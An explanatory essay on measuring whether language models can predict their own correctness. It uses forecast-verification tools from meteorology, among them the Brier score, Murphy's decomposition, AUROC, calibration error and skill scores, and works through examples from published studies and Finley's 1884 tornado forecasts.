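# Reference forecasts and resolution as tests of whether an AI knows what it knows

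## A model's statement of confidence as a forecast

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, write wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. One remedy is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right. If that number is reliable, a user can tell which answers to check. Researchers are also interested in these probabilities because a model that gives high ones when it is right and low ones when it is wrong seems to know what it knows. That appearance can be misleading, and the best tools for testing it come from meteorology, where people have been scoring forecasts of the probability of rain for more than seventy years.

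Suppose someone asks a model how likely it is to correctly name the country that won men's team gymnastics at the 1948 Olympics, and the model replies "80%". That reply is a forecast about the answer it will give next. A grader then resolves the forecast by checking the answer against an answer key, marking "Finland" right or "Switzerland" wrong.

The *target model* is the model whose success is being predicted. The *input*, x, is the question as the model receives it, without the answer, the reasoning or anything that happens inside the model. The *outcome*, o, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The *self-prediction*, p, is the model's probability that the outcome will be 1, here 0.8. The same set-up works for questions other than trivia and for outcomes other than right answers. For example, an experimenter can ask a model how likely it is to refuse a certain request, and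 let o be 1 if it refuses.

A single case proves almost nothing, because 80% forecasts should be wrong one time in five. Experimenters therefore collect hundreds or thousands of pairs of p and o.

### Before the answer or after it

The model gave the 80% before it answered. The questioner could instead have waited for "Finland" and then asked how likely that was to be correct. The two requests require different knowledge, though they sound alike.

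Once the model has answered, whether the answer is correct is a question about sport. Anyone who knows Olympic history can judge it, and someone who knows more than the model will judge it better. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) put this in notation in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. A judgement on a finished answer y estimates P(correct | x, y), which does not include the model that wrote y. A prediction made beforehand estimates P(correct | x, f), where f is the model itself. The difference matters in practice. In experiments for *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), the stronger of two models was better at judging finished answers, which the researchers attributed to its wider knowledge of the correct ones. They then hid the answers to remove that advantage.

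Prediction beforehand is therefore a cleaner test of self-knowledge, but also a harder one. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked the same models for their confidence before and after they answered, and used AUROC to measure how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On mathematics, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.61 before answering and 0.77 after. Models evidently get information from working through a problem that they don't get from the question alone.

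A model asked for a forecast can solve the problem before giving one. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve problems they had not yet attempted. On mathematics, the models trained to reason at length often solved the problem in their reasoning text and then reported on the result, so their forecasts came after the solution. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, avoided this by using factual multiple-choice questions and having the models answer without written reasoning.

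### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a self-prediction is to ask the model for one, either as a percentage or as a phrase from a fixed list. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the list had ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1).

An experimenter with more access to the model can get a forecast without asking it to state its confidence. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability it assigns to "True" or to a particular answer can serve as the forecast. Another method is to have the model answer the question many times and count how often the answers agree, which takes one run per answer. With access to the model's internal activations, the experimenter can fit a *probe*, a small classifier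 that predicts from those activations whether the model will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) groups the methods by the access each one needs.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built a simple probe in *No Answer Needed*, whose test questions include the Olympic one above. They recorded a model's activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They averaged the activations for the questions it went on to get right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the line through the two averages. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that line. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so it has to be converted before it can be used as a forecast like "80%".

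Researchers can also train a model to predict its own success. Yax and colleagues did this with ten models, each fitted with a probe. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's reading had a correlation of 0.73. Both the training and the method of measuring confidence changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. Kale's results suggest that the method matters by itself. In open models that had received no extra training, the best probe's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the confidence the models stated before answering.

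If a model's stated confidence is a poor forecast, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks the information. When a probe forecasts well, it is unclear whether the forecast is the model's or the experimenter's, since the experimenter fitted the probe.

### Scoring the number

The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. For N questions, with pᵢ and oᵢ the self-prediction and outcome on question i:

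B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

The squaring matters because it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the forecaster's real probability of success is q, and it reports p. Its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) doesn't depend on p, so the choice of forecast can't change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80%, and 0.20 for reporting either 60% or 100%.

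Other natural scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.32 for honestly reporting 80% but 0.20 for claiming 100%. Statisticians call a score *proper* when no report has a better expected result than the honest one.

The worry about dishonest reports is as old as the score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could do better by studying the scoring system than by studying the sky. Under the new score, Brier argued, a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself". (Brier summed the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so the scores in the 1950 paper are double today's.)

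The algebra works whether q is a frequency or a degree of belief. Many models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. For these models, q can be the share of correct answers over many runs, which is the quantity Yang and colleagues want a self-prediction to match. Even a perfect forecast of that share incurs an average penalty of q(1 − q) when the grader marks a single answer. If a model always gives the same answer, the outcome is fixed in advance, and q can only be a degree of belief under limited information.

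A proper score encourages honesty only in a forecaster that the score affects, and it doesn't affect a model that hasn't been trained on it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) supplied the incentive by training a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and that outcome. Giving surely wrong answers with 0% confidence would make every forecast perfect but earn 0, while an answer with chance q of being right and an honest forecast earns q − q(1 − q) = q² on average. On a set of questions that call for combining several facts, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 after this training, compared with 0.37 after training for correctness alone. The model stated its confidence after answering, so the result shows that the incentive works but doesn't settle whether the model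 knows what it knows.

### Kadavath and colleagues, 2022

The field took its question from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study used models with up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which are small and old by today's standards. It first tested them on multiple-choice questions and found that the largest models were well calibrated when the options were labelled with letters. Of the options to which a model gave a probability of 80%, for example, about 80% were correct.

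They then tried two kinds of self-assessment. For the first, P(True), the model answered a question, saw its answer presented as a "proposed answer", and had to choose between "True" and "False". The probability it put on "True" was the forecast. Without worked examples, the models gave most answers a probability close to 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration, and showing the model five of its own attempts at the question helped it judge short answers. Kadavath and colleagues wrote that P(True) concerns the world, because whether an answer is valid is an external fact that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

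"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained models to forecast P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. Each model first answered every trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model, with an extra output attached, was then trained to predict the label from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. The forecasts also responded to relevant information in the prompt. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the forecast was 18% for the question alone and 78% with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before it.

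The results were less consistent outside trivia. The trivia-trained model separated its successes from its failures about equally badly on LAMBADA, a story-completion test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.606 and 0.624. Its Brier score was 0.431 on LAMBADA, far worse than always giving 50%, but looked respectable on GSM8K at 0.200. The model gave low probabilities on both tests, and because it failed most of the GSM8K problems, its low forecasts there were usually right. Kadavath and colleagues called the GSM8K scores misleading for this reason.

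In a footnote, they raised a deeper doubt, that the model might be learning only how hard questions are in general and nothing about itself. To check, they took two models of equal size with different training data and looked at the questions that only one of them got right. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions that only A could answer and 0.408 to those that only B could. Model B gave 0.477 to its own and 0.409 to A's. The predictions therefore reflected something specific to each model, but the difference was only about six percentage points. In a second check, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. B was better than A at predicting B (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but A was no better than B at predicting A (0.863 for both).

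*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* concludes that models can learn to predict what they know, and that this ability partly transfers to new kinds of task. The "mostly" is a fair summary of how confident that conclusion is. Later work turned the title into a question, and the forum post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* remarks on how much attention "Do LLMs know what they know?" has received.

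### An argument in four premises

The footnote's doubt leads to a demanding standard for self-knowledge. Spelled out, the argument for it runs:

1. To know what one knows is to tell, case by case, what one will get right from what one will get wrong. Calibration alone is therefore not evidence of it.
2. Anyone who reads the question can do some of this.
3. Only what exceeds a strong forecaster with the input alone counts as evidence of self-knowledge.
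4. What exceeds it comes from the model's access to itself.

If all four hold, a self-prediction shows self-knowledge only so far as it beats a good outside forecaster who has read the same question.

Premise 1 relies on a standard distinction. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) separate how well confidence matches accuracy (calibration) from how well it discriminates between right and wrong answers. The two can differ in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports three confidence signals that had nearly the same calibration error, but one had more than double the resolution of another. Resolution is how much the success rate varies from one forecast value to the next. There is less agreement about what the distinction implies. Kadavath and colleagues held that a model with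 calibrated answers to "do you know the answer to X?" "must know something about what it knows". Premise 1 denies this, because a model could be calibrated by giving its overall success rate every time.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. Obscure questions are easy to recognize, and models tend to fail on the same ones. People disagree about how well a forecaster can predict whether a model will answer correctly just by reading the question.

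Premise 3 is contested because people define introspection differently. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defends a "thicker" notion, on which a model must report on its own state better than another model could with the same external information. On a thinner notion, a self-report can count as introspection without meeting that condition. The thinner notion has some merit, since a student can know that her Latin is weak even if her teacher knows it just as well. A defender of premise 3 can reply that the premise is about evidence. If the teacher could have made the same forecast from the exam paper, the forecast can't show that the student consulted anything in herself.

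The last premise is the most open to attack, because a model can win for reasons other than access to itself. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, fitted probes to several models' activations and found that where one model's activations were best at predicting its own success, they were also very good at predicting the other models' success, because that model represented the questions better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also traces its models' gains in self-prediction to information they saw about past performance, which would be as useful to an outsider. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answers, and took this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

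## Why good calibration can go with no self-knowledge

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right, and two forecasters predict its chance of success on each one. Forecaster A says 60% every time. Forecaster B says 90% on 500 of the questions, and the model gets 400 of those right. B says 50% on the other 500, and the model gets 200 of those right.

A is perfectly calibrated, because it always said 60% and 60% of the answers were right. B's forecasts were all ten points too high. When it said 90%, 80% of the answers were right, and when it said 50%, 40% were right. But B's forecasts are more useful. Someone with time to check half of the answers would catch 300 of the 400 mistakes by checking the ones that B put at 50%. A gave every answer the same forecast, so using its forecasts to choose which half to check would catch only about 200.

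B also has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.24. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score into parts, which helps explain why B's is better.

### Splitting the Brier score

Siegert recounts in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that Murphy's own derivation was long and partly geometrical. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out a shorter one line by line, using the same algebra that shows forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

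Put all the questions that received the same forecast into one group. Group k contains nₖ of the N questions, its forecast is pₖ, and the model's success rate on it is ōₖ. The success rate on all N questions, the base rate, is ō. Within a group, a share ōₖ of the forecasts score (1 − pₖ)² and the rest score pₖ², so the group's average score is

ōₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − ōₖ)pₖ²
= (pₖ − ōₖ)² + ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)

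The term (pₖ − ōₖ)² is the penalty for miscalibration, which is 0.01 in both of B's groups. The term ōₖ(1 − ōₖ) is the penalty that would remain if the forecast matched the group's success rate exactly, because some answers in the group are right and others are wrong. It is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in B's 90% group and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the 50% group, or 0.20 on average.

Without any grouping, the remainder would be ō(1 − ō), which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. B's grouping therefore saves 0.04. In general, the saving is the variance of the groups' success rates:

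Σ(nₖ/N) ōₖ(1 − ōₖ)
= ō(1 − ō) − Σ(nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)²

This holds because the average of ōₖ is ō, and the average of ōₖ² exceeds ō² by exactly that variance. Averaging the group scores over all the groups then gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − ōₖ)²
resolution = Σ(nₖ/N)(ōₖ − ō)²
uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

The name "reliability" is confusing because the term measures error, so a more reliable forecaster has a lower value. Resolution is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds, so no forecaster can change it.

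B's score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.21. A puts every question in one group whose success rate is the base rate, so its reliability and resolution terms are zero and its score is 0.24.

Siegert's article shows that the same terms come from comparing three scores. For B, the forecasts as issued score 0.21, replacing each forecast with its group's success rate gives 0.20, and always forecasting the base rate gives 0.24. Reliability is 0.21 − 0.20, resolution is 0.24 − 0.20, and uncertainty is 0.24.

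This recipe also works with scores that don't square anything. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score (one for which the honest report is the only best report) splits in the same way, with reliability and resolution terms that are never negative. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A's average penalty is 0.673, all of it uncertainty. B's is 0.032 − 0.086 + 0.673 = 0.619. As with the Brier score, A has no resolution and B has some.

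### What recalibration can repair

*Recalibration* replaces each forecast with the success rate that has followed it. For B, every 90% becomes 80% and every 50% becomes 40%, which improves the score from 0.21 to 0.20. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) describes the recalibrated forecast as the one that makes the best use of the information in the original.

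No rule for relabelling old forecasts with new numbers can improve A's. Such a rule must give the same new number to every question that had the same old one, and A gave every question 60%. The result is another constant, and 60% was already the best constant. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves more generally that, after any relabelling, the expected score is a miscalibration penalty plus a remainder that the relabelling can't affect. Zhu and Ebert likewise tell weather forecasters that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

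Weather services routinely correct their forecasts in a similar way, but the correction doesn't make up for worse information. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts with two AI systems. For record heat three days ahead, statistical correction lowered the Brier score of the physics-based forecasts by 14%, while the better AI system scored 24% below the uncorrected forecasts. The remaining gap wasn't entirely a difference in resolution, because the corrected forecasts now predicted records too often.

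Bröcker's paper also defines precisely what it means for one forecaster to be better informed than another. B's forecasts are *sufficient* for A's, meaning that someone who sees only B's forecasts can reproduce A's (by ignoring them and saying 60%), but nobody can reproduce B's from A's. A forecaster whose forecasts are sufficient for another's always has at least as much resolution, but it doesn't always have a better score. For example, a forecaster could sort the questions exactly as B does but say 50% where B says 90%, and 10% where B says 50%. Its resolution would still be 0.04, but its reliability term would be 0.09 and its score would be 0.29, worse than A's. A poor Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't tell what it will get right.

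A is right about one thing, the model's overall success rate. But anyone with the model's past results can calculate that rate, and knowing it doesn't help them tell which answers to trust.

### Other measures and where they disagree

Researchers use several measures that sound like reliability or resolution but can give different results. The table applies some of them to A, B and four variations. "Low B" is the forecaster that gives 50% and 10%. "Scrambled" gives 100% on 600 questions picked at random and 0% on the other 400. "Backwards" gives 0% before every right answer and 100% before every wrong one.

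| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Low B | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Scrambled | 0.24 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Backwards | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between forecast and success rate across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. It doesn't measure resolution, so it ranks A above B, while the Brier score ranks B above A. ECE can also disagree with the reliability term, which squares the distances and so gives large errors more weight. A forecaster that was exactly right on 900 questions and off by 40 points on the other 100 would have an ECE of 0.04, better than B's 0.10, but a reliability term of 0.016,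 worse than B's 0.01.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, not on their calibration, so B, recalibrated B and Low B all get 0.71. B gives the success a higher forecast than the failure in half of all success-failure pairs and the same forecast in another 42%, with each tie counted as half a pair. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* includes a proof that changing forecast values without reversing their order leaves the ROC curve unchanged, except where the change creates ties.

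AUROC also doesn't depend on how common success is, which strongly affects resolution. B forecasts 90% before two thirds of the successes and a quarter of the failures. If those rates held on much harder questions, of which the model got only 6.6% right, B's AUROC would still be 0.71, but its resolution would fall from 0.04 to about 0.003. Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, which is low when nearly every answer is wrong.

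Backwards exposes a weakness of resolution, which measures how far apart the groups' success rates are, regardless of which group had the higher forecast. As Prati and Johari (2026) observe in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a forecaster that is always wrong therefore has the highest possible resolution. Its AUROC is zero. Backwards's forecasts do contain the information, since anyone with the record could make them perfect by swapping the labels. But it would be odd to say that a model knows what it knows if it is certain of failure whenever it is about to succeed, so it makes sense to report both resolution and AUROC.

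*Discrimination* is how much a forecaster's forecasts differ before successes and before failures. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, showed that one can read a record of forecasts and outcomes in two directions. One can ask what outcomes followed each forecast, which leads to reliability and resolution, or what forecasts came before each outcome, which leads to discrimination and AUROC. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, suggests summarizing discrimination as the difference between the average forecasts before the two outcomes. B's average was 77% before right answers and 60% before wrong ones, a difference of 17 points. This summary misses information that a forecaster expresses through small differences in probability. If B had said 61% and 59% instead of 90% and 50%, the difference would have been under one point, but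 resolution and AUROC would have been the same.

The vocabulary isn't settled, unfortunately. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) uses "discrimination" as the name of Murphy's resolution term.

*Sharpness* is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for yes-or-no events means how close they come to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that it is a property of the forecasts alone, so one can measure it without knowing any outcomes. Sharpness therefore can't show whether a forecaster's confidence is justified. Scrambled, for example, is as sharp as a forecaster can be but has no resolution.

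Gneiting and colleagues advise making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, a condition that makes sharpness informative. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* includes a proof that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated forecasts. Recalibration doesn't change forecasts that are already calibrated, so their variance equals their resolution.

They also ran a simulation that shows how little a calibration check can reveal. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a random number and then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on it. An ideal forecaster saw the number and forecast the correct curve each time. A "climatological" forecaster, A's counterpart, knew only the long-run spread of outcomes and gave the same wide curve every time. Both passed the standard check, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecast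 curves. Two other forecasters, whose curves contained deliberate errors, also passed.

### The terms measured on language models

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 report the split for real models. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared models' stated confidence with the readings of a probe. They used two models trained to reason in writing, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, and four sets of factual questions. From each set they took 1,000 questions and had the models answer each one ten times. The probe read the activations after the model had finished its reasoning and just before it wrote the answer. They trained it on TriviaQA questions only, so the other three sets test whether it works on unfamiliar material. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

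| Questions (share right) | Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (73%) | Stated | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| | Probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| EntityQuestions (27%) | Stated | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 |
| | Probe | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open (44%) | Stated | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 |
| | Probe | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 |
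| SimpleQA (7%) | Stated | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| | Probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 |

(Some answers came without a usable confidence, so the uncertainty differs slightly within each pair. The terms don't add up exactly because the researchers grouped the forecasts into ten bins.)

On EntityQuestions, the stated confidence scored 0.455, more than twice as bad as a forecaster that always gave the base rate. Splitting the score shows that overconfidence made it this bad, not complete ignorance, since the stated confidence had a resolution of 0.040, the same as B's. On SimpleQA, the stated confidence was also overconfident, but it had almost no resolution.

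The probe's SimpleQA result is misleading in the other direction. Its Brier score of 0.076 is the lowest in the table, but it is worse than the 0.061 that always forecasting the base rate would have scored. The score is low because the model nearly always fails, as with Kadavath and colleagues' school mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.70, practically the same as B's, though its resolution was a tenth of B's.

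Ministral-3-8B was similar, with an even weaker stated confidence. On TriviaQA its resolution was 0.018, against 0.112 for the probe.

Xi and colleagues found that the probe was usually much worse at picking out the right answers among a model's ten attempts at the same question than across different questions. Its AUROC within a question was only about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. The probe had mainly learned which questions the model could answer, and someone reading the questions might have learned the same. It also missed firm misconceptions, with an average reading of 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where Qwen chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered.

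*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* describes a case where calibration and resolution rank confidence signals in opposite orders. The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions. On 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly, the researchers compared three signals: stated confidence, a probe that predicted whether sampled answers would disagree, and the actual agreement among ten sampled answers.

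| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best calibration error and the worst Brier score. Much as A does, it achieved this by staying near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%. The figures appear to come from signals that the researchers had already recalibrated within each combination. If so, the recalibration partly explains the low calibration errors. Some of the resolution may also come from differences between the combinations, since recalibrating a useless signal within each one would still give higher forecasts for the easier tasks.

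Xi and colleagues found a milder example on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. The original Qwen3-14B's confidence was near 90% for almost every answer. It was better calibrated than a version trained to state its success rate over repeated attempts, with an ECE of 0.085 against 0.109, but the trained version was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.783 against 0.729. Xi and colleagues also cite a comparison of 80 models in which calibration and discrimination were almost uncorrelated.

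### Why users still need calibration

Someone who has to act on these forecasts might object that calibration matters most to them. Suppose that checking an answer costs $1 and missing a mistake costs $7. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above one in seven, or about 14%. A's forecast of that chance is always 40%, so a user who relies on A checks everything and pays $1,000. B's forecast is 10% for half of the questions. A user who relies on B leaves those unchecked and pays $700 for the 100 mistakes among them, plus $500 to check the rest, which is $200 more than with A.

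That cost is why a user should care about calibration, but the user can avoid it without any help from the model. B's record shows that it has been right 80% of the time when it said 90%. A user who knows this checks everything and pays $1,000, as with A. If a missed mistake costs only $3, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above a third. The user of B then checks half of the answers and pays $800, while the user of A still checks them all for $1,000. An outsider can use past data to correct B's calibration, but A's user can't use the same data to work out which answers to check.

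Xi and colleagues tried this repair on Qwen's stated confidence. They used TriviaQA data to fit an increasing curve that converted each stated confidence into a better calibrated one. On new TriviaQA questions, the ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013, about as good as the probe's. The AUROC stayed at 0.825 because an increasing curve doesn't change how the answers are ranked. The Brier score improved from 0.184 to 0.128, but the probe's was still far better at 0.081 because its resolution was still higher.

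On the other three sets of questions, the same curve worked much less well, reducing the average ECE only from 0.542 to 0.274. A correction fitted to one wording of the request also can't be trusted for another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of just 0.13 between confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and confidence on a scale of five verbal labels. Outsiders can therefore supply calibration, but they need past data from similar questions asked in a similar way.

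Training can raise AUROC, which relabelling can't. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen to state the probe's readings as its own confidence, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.825 to 0.928 on TriviaQA and from 0.715 to 0.783 on the other sets. They also found that the probe's ranking, rather than its numbers, improved calibration on unfamiliar questions. A version trained on the model's measured success rates had an average ECE of 0.228 on the unfamiliar sets. Training with the probe's numbers, assigned in the order of the success rates, gave an ECE of 0.233. Training with the success rates, reassigned in the probe's order, lowered it to 0.145.

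The objector does have one good point, which is that a correction from old data can't keep a forecaster calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Without further training, the probe had an ECE of about 0.015 both on TriviaQA, where Qwen got 73% right, and on EntityQuestions, where it got 27% right. It must have given lower forecasts on the harder set, and separating hard sets from easy ones is a form of resolution. This may not require self-knowledge, though, since a person who read both sets of questions might also have given lower forecasts on the harder one.

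## How weather forecasters define skill

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of three months of tornado forecasts. Twice a day, Finley had studied the weather maps and judged whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Finley counted these judgements as forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", and more than 95% of them were right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, adds up the published figures:

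| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's accuracy was (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have done better by forecasting "no tornado" every time. That forecast would have been right on 2,752 of the 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%.

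Finley did know something about tornadoes, though. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. This knowledge barely shows in his 96.6% accuracy, which comes almost entirely from the rarity of tornadoes.

Meteorologists therefore distinguish accuracy from skill. *Accuracy* is how closely the forecasts match what happened, and *skill* is how much more accurate they are than a *reference forecast*, usually one that anybody could make. The online verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, explains that the distinction is needed because forecasts can be more accurate simply when the weather is easier to forecast. Forecasts with low accuracy can also be skilful. An outlook that says whether next season will be cold, average or warm shows skill if it is right 40% of the time, since a guess would be right only a third of the time.

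Gilbert tried to measure skill by removing the lucky hits. Someone who made 100 "tornado" forecasts at random would have expected 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Finley had 28, and on 123 occasions there was a tornado, a forecast of one, or both. Subtracting the lucky hits from both numbers gives 26.2/121.2 = 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure that November. He imagined a mixture of infallible and random forecasts that would produce Finley's table, and calculated that 52% would have to be infallible. According to Murphy, later researchers rediscovered these measures more than once, and forecasters still use them.

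### The skill score

The usual measure today is the skill score:

skill score = 1 − S/S_ref

S is the forecast's score and S_ref is the reference forecast's score on the same cases. The formula works for any score that is zero for a perfect forecast and higher for worse ones. The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that scores the same as the reference, and negative for one that scores worse.

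If we score forecasts by their number of errors, whether Finley had skill seems to depend on the reference forecast. Finley made 95 errors, and forecasting "no tornado" every time would have made 51, so his skill score against that reference is 1 − 95/51 = −0.86. A forecaster who made 100 "tornado" forecasts at random would have made about 147 errors on average. Against that reference, Finley's skill score is 1 − 95/147, or about 0.36, the figure in CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*.

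For probability forecasts, S is usually the Brier score, and the simplest reference is A's forecast from the previous section, which always gives the base rate. Its Brier score is the uncertainty term, ō(1 − ō). Putting Murphy's decomposition into the formula gives

Brier skill score
= 1 − (reliability − resolution + uncertainty)/uncertainty
= (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

B's skill score is therefore (0.04 − 0.01)/0.24 = 0.125. Recalibration removes the reliability penalty and raises the score to 0.04/0.24, or about 0.167. A's score is zero. Low B, which sorted the questions exactly as B did but gave far lower probabilities, scores (0.04 − 0.09)/0.24, or about −0.21.

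A forecast has positive skill against the base rate only if its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty. Low B has as much resolution as B but fails this test.

Finley's forecasts have the same problem. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, their Brier skill score is −0.90. If the phrases mean 28% and 0.9%, the score is 0.14, which is slightly generous because those percentages come from the record we are scoring. Finley's words, "favourable" and "unfavourable", fit the second reading better. Within months of Finley's paper, the mathematician M. H. Doolittle responded with a new measure that gave the forecasts 0.142. For yes-or-no forecasts, Doolittle's formula equals resolution divided by uncertainty, so it gives the skill that Finley's forecasts would have after recalibration.

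### Chance, climatology and persistence

Weather forecasters mainly use three reference forecasts. *Chance* is a forecast made at random. *Climatology* is a forecast that always gives the event's long-run frequency for that place and season, which can differ greatly between places. *Persistence* is a forecast that current conditions will continue. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that persistence usually has some skill but is so simple that any forecasting system should be able to beat it.

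The choice of reference forecast can decide whether a forecaster is judged skillful. In a hypothetical town, it rains on half of all days, and each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. A company there sells forecasts that give a 75% chance of rain after a wet day and 25% after a dry one. Its Brier score is 0.1625, which is the sum of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the weather's remaining unpredictability and 0.05² = 0.0025 for being five percentage points off.

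| Reference | Its Brier score | The company's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance: 0% or 100% on the toss of a coin | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Climatology: always 50% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Persistence: 100% after a wet day, 0% after a dry one | 0.20 | 0.19 |
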